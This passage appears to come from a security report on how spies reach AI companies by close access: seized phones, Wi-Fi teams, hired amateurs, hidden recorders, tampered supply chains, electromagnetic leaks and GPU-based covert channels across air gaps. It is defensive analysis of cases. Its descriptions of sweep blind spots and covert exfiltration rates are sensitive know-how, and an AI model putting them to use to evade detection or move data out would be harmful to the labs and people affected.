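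Citizen Lab found strong similarities between the spyware on the phone and Monokle, which Lookout had attributed in 2019 to a Russian defence contractor, and concluded that the new program was either an updated Monokle or reused much of its code. The main evidence that the FSB installed it is Parubets's account of how long the agency held the phone, which fits well with the forensic evidence of what was on it. The spyware would also have let the FSB check whether its unwilling source was following its instructions.

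Unlike Parubets, who gave up his password, the Serbian journalist Slaviša Milanov never told anyone his passcode. Police stopped his car in February 2024 and took him to a station, where he left his phone, switched off, at the reception desk. When he got it back, he saw that someone had changed its settings.

Amnesty International's security laboratory examined the phone and found traces of a product from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells police forces tools for unlocking phones. It also found previously unknown spyware, which it named NoviSpy. NoviSpy could take screenshots, copy contacts and files, and switch on the microphone or camera. In its December 2024 report, Amnesty described further infections of activists' phones, including one during the owner's interview at the offices of the BIA, Serbia's security agency. Amnesty linked NoviSpy to the BIA because the program sent data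 to servers connected with the agency.

The BIA and the Serbian police rejected the findings. But in February 2025 Cellebrite stopped some of its Serbian customers from using its products. That month, Amnesty reported that someone had used Cellebrite's tools on a student protester's phone in December 2024.

In 2025, Citizen Lab found FlexiSPY, a commercial spying app, on the phones of Kenyan filmmakers whose devices the police had confiscated in May. In December, Reporters Without Borders described spyware on the phone of a Belarusian journalist, who had been told to leave it in a locker during questioning by the country's KGB. The journalist had earlier unlocked the phone in front of an officer, who may have seen the passcode.

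All these people were activists, journalists or suspected opponents of a government. None worked for a foreign technology company, so the cases are evidence that governments use this method, but not that they use it against such companies. The method seems to require little sophistication if the owner can be forced or tricked into revealing the passcode. Recent phones make the Serbian approach somewhat harder. Since late 2024, iPhones have restarted themselves after about three days without being unlocked, and Google added a similar feature to Android in 2025. A restart removes the encryption keys from the phone's memory, so unlocking tools can extract less data.

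The examples also show how much detection depends on luck. Parubets and Milanov each noticed something odd and knew whom to ask. A tired engineer whose phone was taken away for an hour at an airport might notice nothing wrong with it and then take it into the office.

### Loan devices and travel bans

Official travel advice has been fairly consistent for years. The US counterintelligence centre and the FBI tell business travellers to leave behind any device they can do without, to assume that hotels offer no privacy, and not to trust the hotel safe. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends loan phones and laptops for travel to risky places. These hold only what the trip requires, and the company wipes or discards them afterwards.

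The practice now extends to visits between allies. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the European Commission was giving some staff basic laptops and disposable phones for trips to the United States. The Commission confirmed that it had updated its travel advice but denied issuing written instructions about disposable phones.

A clean device works well against copying at the border because it holds almost nothing for an officer to copy. It also deals with Parubets's problem, as long as nobody connects it to the company's systems after the trip. Xu Yanjun, who wanted the GE Aviation engineer to bring his work computer to Europe, would have got little from an empty loan laptop.

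However, Xu had also prepared a list of technical questions, and a clean laptop doesn't stop an engineer from answering them. The laptop also stops being clean once the traveller signs in to the company's email or chat, because whoever controls it can then read anything that account can reach. Companies can limit this by giving travellers temporary accounts with little access, but then people can't do much work on the trip, and some will use their personal phones instead.

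A ban on travel to certain countries goes further than lending employees laptops, because it keeps both the people and the devices away from hostile police. But employees with parents in China or Russia would have to choose between their job and seeing their family, and some might travel without telling anyone. The company would then know less about the risk than if it had allowed the trip and lent them a phone.

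A ban on travel to one country does not protect staff in others. Xu arranged to meet the engineer in Belgium, and the Syrian officials reportedly lost their files in London and Vienna. A company that banned trips to China but let staff take their normal laptops to a conference in Singapore would still be exposed to any service willing to send a team there.

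## Operating near the target: Wi-Fi teams and surveillance of staff

A proximity operation is a kind of close access in which the attacker has to be within radio range or sight of the target but doesn't enter the building. The attacker might be in a car with an antenna in the company's car park, at the next table in a café, or in the car behind an employee driving home. Such an operation can reach even an employee who never travels and whose laptop nobody else touches.

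Being near the target helps an attacker because many defences are designed for attackers who are far away. A company can take a system off the internet, or ask for a code from the employee's phone as well as a password, but its Wi-Fi may still require only a password, and the signal reaches the street. Phones are similarly exposed because they connect to whichever mobile mast has a good signal. A device called an IMSI catcher imitates a mast to identify nearby phones and sometimes intercept their calls. Little stops someone standing behind an employee from reading their screen.

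### The GRU team in The Hague

Four Russian military intelligence (GRU) officers landed in Amsterdam on 10 April 2018. Their diplomatic passports had almost identical serial numbers, DutchNews.nl (2018) reported. Their target was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the international ban on such weapons. The OPCW was then examining the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Dutch officials weren't sure whether the operation was connected to that case, according to The Journal.

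Two of the men, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, were hackers, and the other two supported them with human intelligence. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018) analyses the slides that Dutch military intelligence showed to the press. It compares the group to the American teams that combine CIA officers with technical specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA).

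The team hired a car and parked it at the Marriott hotel next to the OPCW's offices. They had put Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot and hidden its antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The Dutch believed the equipment could break into Wi-Fi connections from a distance, identify the users and intercept their login details. Serebriakov's backpack held more antennas and a device costing about $100 that imitates a Wi-Fi network, so that people nearby connect to it by mistake. If the team had got in, hackers in Moscow would probably have taken over the operation.

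Dutch and British intelligence had been following the men. At about 4:30 p.m. on 13 April, Dutch officers interrupted them while their equipment was running. Morenets tried to destroy a smartphone. The team was carrying $20,000 and €20,000 in cash. Countries usually expel spies who have diplomatic cover, and the Dutch put all four men on a plane to Moscow.

The Wi-Fi networks saved on Serebriakov's laptop showed that it had been in Rio de Janeiro in August 2016, in Lausanne that September, and in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017, where it joined a network linked to the investigation into the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The first two trips apparently succeeded. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Attorney Brady Announces Charges Against 7 Russian Military Hackers*, the team got into a US anti-doping official's email account in Rio and stole a Canadian anti-doping official's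 login details in Lausanne. The indictment, hosted by the National Security Archive, says the team planned to go on from The Hague to a Swiss chemical laboratory in Spiez. No court has tried these allegations, but the laptop is good evidence that the men had been where prosecutors placed them.

Russia said the four were technical experts who had come to check the cyber security of its diplomatic missions. That doesn't explain why they were running an antenna outside the OPCW.

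*The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* argues that the GRU's officers carried a laptop with two years of incriminating records because the GRU thought the risk of getting caught in the Netherlands was low, and that they would have been more careful in a hostile country. The consequences were mild, since the men were home within hours. A month later the GRU targeted the OPCW again with phishing emails, according to the Dutch newspaper *NRC*.

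The OPCW's own security staff don't appear to have discovered the team. Two intelligence services did, and a company can't count on them to watch for a similar team outside its offices.

### Igor D'iu and Palantir

In November 2026 American prosecutors described a much less professional operation in Palo Alto, California. A grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, on charges of acting as an agent of a foreign government, conspiring to do so, interstate stalking and identity document fraud (U.S. Department of Justice, *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*, 2026). The indictment doesn't name the company he allegedly targeted, but two people familiar with the case told Reuters that it was Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in the war with Russia.

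D'iu had no known background in intelligence. He came from Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, and had worked in fitness clubs, tattoo parlours and transport, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* (2026). His mother told the BBC he had left home about a year earlier to work as a security guard.

Investigators say people on the messaging app Telegram recruited him and then directed him from abroad. These handlers told him he was working for "the Motherland". He flew to Mexico by way of Istanbul and crossed illegally into the United States in the summer of 2026. There the handlers had him buy laptops, phones and other equipment (Miller 2026, *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*).

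*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of what D'iu allegedly did next. He photographed employees' laptop screens at two cafés a short walk from Palantir's office. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, to "collect data from any Company employees in range". These assignments lasted from a few minutes to three hours. For one, he left the laptop somewhere in the middle of the night and came back for it later.

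The rest of his work concerned the employees. His handlers sent him dossiers on several of them, including an executive, with their home addresses, relatives, careers and "strengths and weaknesses". His tasks included knocking on doors disguised as a food delivery driver to check who lived there. A case officer assessing possible recruits and someone planning to frighten or attack the employees would both want much the same information. Prosecutors say the purpose was to "target and harass" the staff, and nothing they have published suggests that anyone tried to recruit an employee.

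On 3 September D'iu followed a woman's car from Palantir's Palo Alto office for nearly 30 miles towards San Francisco. He made illegal turns and ran a red light as she tried to get away, and she called the police. They traced him through the driving licence he had used to rent his Lexus, which Palantir's security cameras had recorded outside the office in the days before. D'iu told the police he had wanted to ask her on a date.

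He changed cars, bought a new SIM card and left for Nevada on his handlers' orders, but returned several weeks later to continue. The FBI meanwhile intercepted forged identity documents being sent to him from Kyrgyzstan. It also found that he had used accounts in his own name to search for employees' addresses and for ways around US border checkpoints. When agents searched his home in October, they found the Wi-Fi equipment, the dossiers and about $18,000 in cash. He had received three payments of $15,000 from couriers.

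The court filings don't say whether D'iu or his handlers obtained any data. A person familiar with Palantir's thinking told Reuters that the attempted breach had failed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *DOJ charges Russia for acting as foreign agent*. That may be true, but Palantir has a reason to want people to believe it, and the company would struggle to know what a photograph of a screen had captured.

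D'iu pleaded not guilty on 24 November, and his next hearing is on 17 December, according to RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency. Prosecutors must prove that he agreed to act under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. His own account may not settle that, because he seems to have known his handlers only as strangers on Telegram.

### The Bulgarian ring

An earlier, larger case in London also involved people without formal training working for Russia. In March 2025 a jury there convicted three Bulgarians living in Britain of conspiring to spy. Three others, including the group's leader, Orlin Roussev, had pleaded guilty. The six included a beautician, a decorator and a laboratory assistant. In May a judge sentenced them to between five and almost eleven years in prison.

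Roussev took instructions over Telegram from Jan Marsalek, an Austrian fugitive and former executive at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020. Marsalek acted as an intermediary for Russian intelligence. The group followed journalists and dissidents around Europe. Roussev kept a large collection of surveillance equipment in a former guesthouse in Great Yarmouth, England.

One of its plans was to take IMSI catchers to Patch Barracks, an American base in Stuttgart, Germany. The group believed Ukrainian soldiers were training there on Patriot air defence missiles. Collecting the identities of the soldiers' phones could have helped Russia recognise those phones later in Ukraine and locate the missiles. The police arrested most of the group in February 2023, before it could carry out the plan.

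The plan didn't require anyone to enter the base or read any messages. The same technique used outside an AI company's office would produce a list of phones that people regularly bring to work there, which would help an intelligence service work out whom to follow.

### Disposable operatives

D'iu and probably most of the Bulgarians were disposable operatives, people whom a service hires for particular jobs and is willing to lose. Russia had reason to use more of them because European governments expelled many of its intelligence officers after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine (Sahuquillo, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*, 2026). Ukraine's military intelligence says that Russian services look for young or vulnerable people in the European Union on Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord and offer them $1,500 to $3,000 (УНН, *россия вербует агентов в ЕС через Telegram,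 WhatsApp и Discord*, 2026). Ukraine has an interest in publicising this because it is at war with Russia, but the pattern fits what the FBI alleges.

This method was in use before the expulsions. The FBI affidavit against D'iu, published by the Justice Department, mentions a Mexican citizen who travelled to Miami for a supposed Russian official in February 2020 to find out someone's number plate and where they parked.

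Hiring people like this moves most of the risk from the service to the recruit. D'iu faces up to 21 years in prison, while the officers caught in The Hague flew home. But exposure made those officers much less useful for work abroad, and the GRU would have had to train replacements. The people who hired D'iu can look for someone else on Telegram, and he can probably tell the FBI very little about them.

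The part of D'iu's operation that took place in Palo Alto was cheap. His three payments came to $45,000, though that excludes his travel, his equipment and his handlers' time. RAND's scale can make close access look like something only elite teams do, because it includes physical operations only from OC4 upwards, where the budget is $10 million.

In The Hague, the GRU sent its hackers to the target with their equipment, whereas D'iu only had to put a laptop in the right place for someone abroad to operate. A state can therefore keep its few good hackers safely at home and pay an amateur to place the equipment near the building. This would still be a state operation in RAND's terms, but a security guard looking for a professional spy might not recognise it as one.

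Amateurs have serious weaknesses. D'iu allegedly brought in the police by following a frightened woman for 30 miles, and gave them evidence by searching under his own name. There is no public evidence that his operation produced anything useful. But the Bulgarians lasted from 2020 until 2023, so amateurs don't always fail quickly, and the ones who get caught are likely to be the careless ones. Someone who photographed screens in a café but never followed anybody home would have given Palantir's staff much less reason to call the police.

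### The "nearest neighbor" intrusion

Hackers can also get close to a building without sending anyone. Volexity, an American cybersecurity company, discovered such a case in early 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine. The hackers attacked an organisation in Washington, D.C., to get data from people there who worked on Ukraine, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*.

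SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* explains how the hackers got in. They first guessed some employees' passwords by trying them on one of the organisation's internet-facing services, but they couldn't log in because the service also required a second form of identification. The organisation's Wi-Fi had weaker protection, but the hackers were thousands of miles away, far out of range.

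They solved this by hacking a different organisation across the street. On its network they found a computer with both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled it over the wired connection and used the adapter to join the victim's Wi-Fi. Volexity found that the attackers had also broken into a third nearby organisation and connected from there to both the others. According to TechSpot, the attackers kept trying to get back in after Volexity discovered them.

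Volexity at first had difficulty identifying the hackers, partly because they mostly used tools already on the victims' computers. In April 2024 Microsoft published technical details of a Russian group that closely matched what Volexity had seen. Western governments identify the group, best known as APT28, with GRU Unit 26165. Morenets and Serebriakov belonged to the same unit, so it had apparently found a way to break into Wi-Fi networks from Moscow, after its officers tried to do so from a car park in 2018.

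This still counts as close access, because a machine has to be near the target even if no person is. Volexity also compared it to close access, and pointed out that the hackers didn't risk arrest. But they needed a valid password, a neighbour they could hack and a suitable computer within range. The method also wouldn't have let them read a screen in a café or find out where an executive lives. That may be why someone still thought it worth sending D'iu to Palo Alto in 2026.

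The method makes a company's security depend partly on its neighbours. An AI lab in a San Francisco office block may be within range of dozens of other firms' computers, which it has no right to inspect. A data centre surrounded by a few hundred metres of its own empty land is much less exposed.

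## Listening devices and altered equipment

A bug is a hidden device that collects what people say in a room or type on a machine there. It can pick up what executives say in a meeting, most of which never reaches a Wi-Fi network where a team in the car park could intercept it. A bug hidden inside equipment is an implant, the term for any hardware or software secretly added to equipment to collect data or give access.

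A bug needs a sensor, power, a way to get the recording out and someone to place it. The sensor is usually a microphone, which has to be close enough to hear, and this limits where a searcher has to look. If the bug runs on a battery, someone has to replace it when it runs out. Mains power lasts, but it ties the bug to a socket or an appliance that an electrician may open. If the bug transmits, other people can also receive the signal. A recorder that only stores sound emits much less, but someone has to come back for it. Whoever places the bug may walk past a camera or meet a colleague who wonders why they are there.

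Some listening methods don't require anyone to enter the room. For example, a laser beam reflected off a window can pick up the vibrations that speech causes in the glass, but the equipment needs a clear view of the window.

### The Great Seal in Moscow

On 4 August 1945 a group from the Young Pioneers, the Soviet children's organisation, gave the American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. He hung it in his residence. The carving contained a listening device that the Americans later called "the Thing", and according to the podcast Malicious Life nobody detected it for nearly seven years.

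The device was a small metal cavity closed by a thin membrane and connected to a short antenna, with no battery, wires or electronic components. Soviet operators outside aimed a radio signal of the right frequency at the building, and the antenna sent some of it back. Voices in the room made the membrane vibrate, which altered the returning signal, and the operators could recover the speech from those changes. When their transmitter was off, the device in the seal emitted no signal.

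This solved the power problem, and the Americans placed the bug themselves. The radio signal was the remaining weakness. In the early 1950s British and American radio operators in Moscow overheard conversations from American premises, but the first searches found nothing. In September 1952 George Kennan, then the ambassador, dictated an old diplomatic message aloud to give the Soviets something to listen to, while a technician walked around the residence with a receiver and traced the signal to the seal. If the Soviets had stopped listening during the search, he would probably have missed it.

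Finding the device also gave the Americans a design to study. The CIA and the Dutch security service tried to build a similar one to bug the Soviet ambassador's office in The Hague. A Dutch laboratory produced its first version in 1955 but didn't have one that worked reliably until 1965.

### Project GUNMAN

In January 1983 the French found a bug inside a teleprinter at their Moscow embassy and warned the Americans, according to the Crypto Museum, an online collection of cipher equipment. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, examined the bug and worried that the US embassy had similar ones. *Learning from the Enemy*, Maneki's declassified history for the agency, describes how it checked.

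The embassy held more than ten tons of equipment that the Soviets might have altered. In 1984 the NSA shipped in replacements and moved the old machines to its headquarters in Maryland, without telling most embassy staff why. Its technicians took the equipment apart and X-rayed it. On 23 July they found a bug in an IBM Selectric, an electric typewriter common in offices.

According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *NSA's GUNMAN Project found typewriter implants in U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (2024), sixteen typewriters at the U.S. embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad contained bugs that the KGB had been using since 1976. The bugs had therefore worked for up to eight years.

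Each bug sat inside a metal bar that looked like a normal part of the typewriter. It used sensors instead of a microphone to detect the movement of the parts that selected each character, which was enough to work out what someone was typing. The bug stored the information and sent it in short bursts to a nearby listening post. Some versions ran on batteries, and others drew power from the typewriter.

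Earlier inspections had missed the bugs because they transmitted in brief bursts, on frequencies close to those of Soviet television. The KGB could also switch the bugs off remotely when it expected an inspection. Someone who opened the typewriter would have seen an ordinary bar. The X-ray could reveal a bug even when it was switched off.

The embassy's codes gave no protection against the bugged typewriters, because secretaries typed messages before anyone encrypted them. Staff guarded their cipher machines closely but took less care with typewriters, which the KGB probably altered as they passed through Soviet customs. The Americans might not have known where to look without the French warning, and they have never published a full account of what the KGB learned. The equivalent at an AI company might be a keyboard or a conference phone, which few people think of as sensitive.

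### The recording device at OpenAI

The device found at OpenAI appears to have been much simpler than either Soviet bug. According to the prosecutors' complaint, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September 2026 in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

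Meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. A recorder there could have captured an algorithmic insight if someone explained it aloud, but not model weights.

The complaint accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Security cameras showed him near the room, which he had no authority to use, on several dates before the discovery. An image from 5 October shows a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says he was planting the device that day, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier. The complaint also alleges that he used his wife's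 AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder.

If the allegations are true, the device drew its power from the television, but its owner still had to check on it and was recorded on camera doing so. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that he faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

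Prosecutors have, however, described contacts with Saudi Arabia in arguing that Alfozan might flee. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) quotes a court memo alleging that in 2025 and 2026 he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. He also said he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested.

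Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors said his wife and son left the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. His lawyers replied that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before anyone allegedly installed a recorder. They said he planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and had an interview for US citizenship in November.

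These contacts could have an innocent explanation. Governments and companies openly compete for AI engineers, and the person who wrote to Alfozan was offering him a job. The published messages contain no instruction to record anything. But they don't rule out state direction, because an intelligence service could use a job offer to develop a source, as several Chinese cases show.

On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan. One concern was a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover his whole bond, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. Tse ordered his release on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He put up half of the $1 million bond, and three old friends guaranteed the rest (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders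 Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

Alfozan's lawyer asked for his release, saying prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the lawyer had wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December.

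Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of meetings, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. They think many of the recordings may contain trade secrets. This comes from Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), a local report that also repeats the mistake about 5 October. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) adds that prosecutors accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones. Dozens of recordings would mean the bugging lasted much longer than the two days between 28 and 30 September.

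The recordings would be strong evidence for the charge he faces, but much weaker evidence of espionage unless prosecutors can also show that he sent one to somebody or that somebody asked him to make one. In the Twitter case, a Saudi official's note showed that the information had arrived, and prosecutors have described nothing comparable here. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

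OpenAI also described the recorder as sophisticated and designed to evade detection. That may be true of its electronics, but it was hidden in toilet paper, and a state's technical service would probably have hidden it better. Based on the public evidence, one engineer with a staff badge could have done all of this.

### Equipment altered before it arrives

Someone who alters equipment before delivery doesn't have to enter the building, since the customer installs the implant. One method is interdiction, in which an intelligence service intercepts equipment in transit, alters it and sends it on to the target.

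The best evidence comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. An internal NSA article from 2010, published in 2014, describes how the agency diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, where its staff installed implants, repackaged the equipment and put it back in transit. Photographs show people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. The article calls these operations some of the most productive of the NSA's hacking unit. In one case, an implant contacted the agency several months after delivery and gave it access to the customer's network.

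An NSA catalogue that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 has about 50 pages of such tools. One was a USB plug with a hidden radio, which cost just over $1 million for 50. The hacking cable Sella Nevo described costs $180, so an ordinary criminal can now afford some of what the NSA paid about $20,000 for around 2008. The catalogue shows that the tools existed, but not how often anyone used them.

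Cisco said it had not helped the NSA, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The company later said it sometimes shipped equipment for sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, so that an interceptor wouldn't know which box to open. An interceptor also needs access to the delivery route. The NSA could intercept shipments passing through places where it had legal authority or partners, but a Chinese service would find it harder to divert a delivery inside the United States. It might have better opportunities during manufacturing, because Asian factories make or assemble much of the hardware in American data centres.

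In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied the report in detail. British and American security officials said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. *Bloomberg* stood by its reporting. The NSA documents show that the method is feasible, but this story isn't good evidence that anyone used it against those companies.

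### Crypto AG

A state can also own the supplier. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The NSA helped design weaknesses into many of the company's machines so that American and German codebreakers could read messages that the customers thought were secure.

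The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed this in February 2020, using an internal CIA history and German records. The CIA history called the operation the "intelligence coup of the century". A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed that November that the CIA had controlled the company, and found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. The CIA may have exaggerated its success in its own history, but the Swiss parliament had no reason to flatter the agency and supported the main facts.

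Crypto AG's cipher machines had none of a bug's usual weaknesses. Customers bought and installed the machines themselves, then sent the encrypted messages by radio, which the NSA was already intercepting. The flaw was in the encryption algorithm and every machine of a given model had the same parts, so an X-ray would have shown nothing unusual.

Most of Crypto AG's employees didn't know who owned it, but some of its engineers noticed that the encryption was weaker than it should have been. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement. The *Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the company's machines, yet many customers kept buying them. The BND had left by then, but the CIA stayed until 2018. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company, so the operation missed two of the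 most important targets.

A foreign intelligence service would more plausibly recruit an engineer at a supplier of AI chips than buy the supplier, because a purchase today would cost billions and attract regulators' attention. The engineer could add a flaw to a design that the company then shipped to all its customers.

### What sweeps and inspections find

In a technical sweep, people use instruments to search a room for bugs. Equipment inspection means checking a particular machine for changes. Each method relies on detecting something that bugs usually require, so it misses bugs that work without it.

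| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand | Objects out of place, such as a recorder in a USB port | A bug inside a part that looks normal |
| Scanning for radio signals | A bug that is transmitting | A recorder that only stores sound, or a transmitter that is switched off |
| Scanning for semiconductors, the materials in electronic chips | Hidden electronics, even when switched off | The Moscow resonator, which had none |
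| X-raying equipment | Added or altered parts, as in the typewriters | A flaw in the original design |
| Checking the signatures of built-in software | Changes that the maker didn't approve | Added hardware, or flaws the maker approved |

Scanning for semiconductors is also difficult in a modern office because legitimate electronics contain them. A conference room might have a television, a video camera, several microphones and a dozen laptops. Searchers need to know what should be inside each device, and the best way to find out is to compare it with an identical one from a trusted source. This comparison works against interdiction, which alters only a few machines, but fails if the supplier has altered all of them.

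Listening devices can also be built into the structure of a building. The United States began a new embassy in Moscow in 1979 and let Soviet workers cast concrete sections away from the site. American inspectors later found listening devices throughout the structure and stopped the work in 1985. The United States replaced the top floors with new ones built by American workers with security clearances, and the embassy opened in 2000. An AI company that rents part of an office building can't rebuild its floors, but it can hold its most sensitive meetings in a room that it has built and furnished itself and that has no television.

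A sweep can also find only devices that are in the room that day. If someone leaves a recorder there for two days at a random time, a monthly sweep has roughly a one in fifteen chance of catching it. Between sweeps, a lab can protect the room by keeping unauthorised people out and reviewing the camera footage when they get in.

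## Emanations: reading data from stray signals

Sweeps and inspections look for things an intruder has added, but unaltered equipment can also leak data through emanations, the unintended electromagnetic, acoustic or power signals it produces while it works.

### Why computers leak

A computer stores data as electrical voltages, and switching a bit from 0 to 1 takes a small current. Any changing current creates an electromagnetic field, and the wires around it act as antennas. Switching eight bits takes more current than switching one, so the strength of the signal depends on the data. It also depends on the operation. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo gave the example of RSA, a common encryption method that performs a long series of squarings and multiplications. These use different amounts of electricity, so someone who tracks the power consumption can break the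 encryption within minutes.

Whether anyone can read such a signal depends on range, noise and repetition. A probe a few millimetres from a chip can pick up the field from one small part of it, but that field fades quickly with distance. Radio waves travel further, but a receiver picks up the whole machine's signals mixed with those of its neighbours and the office Wi-Fi. Repetition helps because averaging recordings of the same calculation keeps the signal while random noise partly cancels out. Averaging 100 recordings cuts the noise to about a tenth. A model uses the same weights for every answer, so an eavesdropper gets plenty of repetition, but there are a great many weights to read.

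### From cipher machines to computer screens

In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs was testing a machine that encrypted teleprinter messages. An instrument across the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine advanced, and the researcher found that the spikes revealed the original text. According to *TEMPEST*, an internal NSA history released in 2008, Bell had already sold the machine to the US armed forces as secure.

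The Army's Signal Corps doubted that the technique would work outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from the Corps's code centre in New York and recorded its stray signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text the centre had been encrypting.

Bell then built a shielded version, but the Army rejected it and told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across around their code centres. After the war the problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read text from the same type of machine at a point a quarter of a mile down its signal line. The NSA tested every other cipher machine, found that they all leaked, and gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST. Sound leaked information too, but a microphone usually had to be in the same room, and even a sheet of paper in front of a keyboard could spoil the recording.

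The Americans also suspected that others were listening. In 1962 an officer in Japan noticed a hidden antenna about 100 feet from a small US code centre, and it was gone by the next day. Two years later, searchers at the US embassy in Moscow found a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area, though neither find proves that anyone read a message.

The public learned of this much later, in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a television set with some cheap added electronics could reproduce the picture on a computer screen hundreds of metres away. His method relied on the screen redrawing the same picture dozens of times a second. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* explains that reading text on modern high-resolution screens requires more advanced signal processing, but that amateurs can now afford it. Some flat panels are at least as vulnerable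 as the old tubes. An AI researcher's screen may be a better target than the model, since a few readable sentences could contain an algorithmic insight.

### Covert channels across an air gap

Van Eck and the Bell engineers only listened to machines that leaked signals by accident. In a covert channel, malware deliberately makes a machine send data through a signal that nobody thinks of as a connection. Both methods can cross an air gap, so people often confuse them, but a covert channel works only if someone has already put malware on the isolated machine, for example through an implant or an insider.

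In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) built such a channel with GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. Their malware made the GPU alternate between calculating and moving data in memory, which changed the current in its power cable and so the magnetic field around the cable. By varying how fast the GPU alternated, the malware could send ones and zeros to a magnetic sensor on the other side of a wall. The activity also produced radio waves, which a directional antenna could receive from further away. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University had earlier demonstrated channels that used heat, fan noise and display cables.

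| Signal | Experiment | Highest data rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from a neighbouring computer | Guri and colleagues, 2015 | 8 bits an hour | Up to 40 cm |
| Noise of a cooling fan | Guri and colleagues, 2016 | 900 bits an hour | Up to 8 m |
| Radio waves from a display cable | Guri and colleagues, 2014 | 480 bits a second | 1 to 7 m |
| Magnetic field of a GPU's power cable | Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | 133 bits a second | Up to 35 cm |
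| Radio waves from a GPU | Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | 133 bits a second | 14 m |

At 133 bits a second, a 20-character password takes just over a second to send and a page of text about three minutes, but a terabyte of weights would take about 1,900 years. A covert channel this slow therefore suits a short secret, such as the key to an encrypted file that the thief has already copied. An insider who can install the malware needed for the channel might find it easier to memorise a page of text than to transmit it this way.

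### Experiments on neural networks

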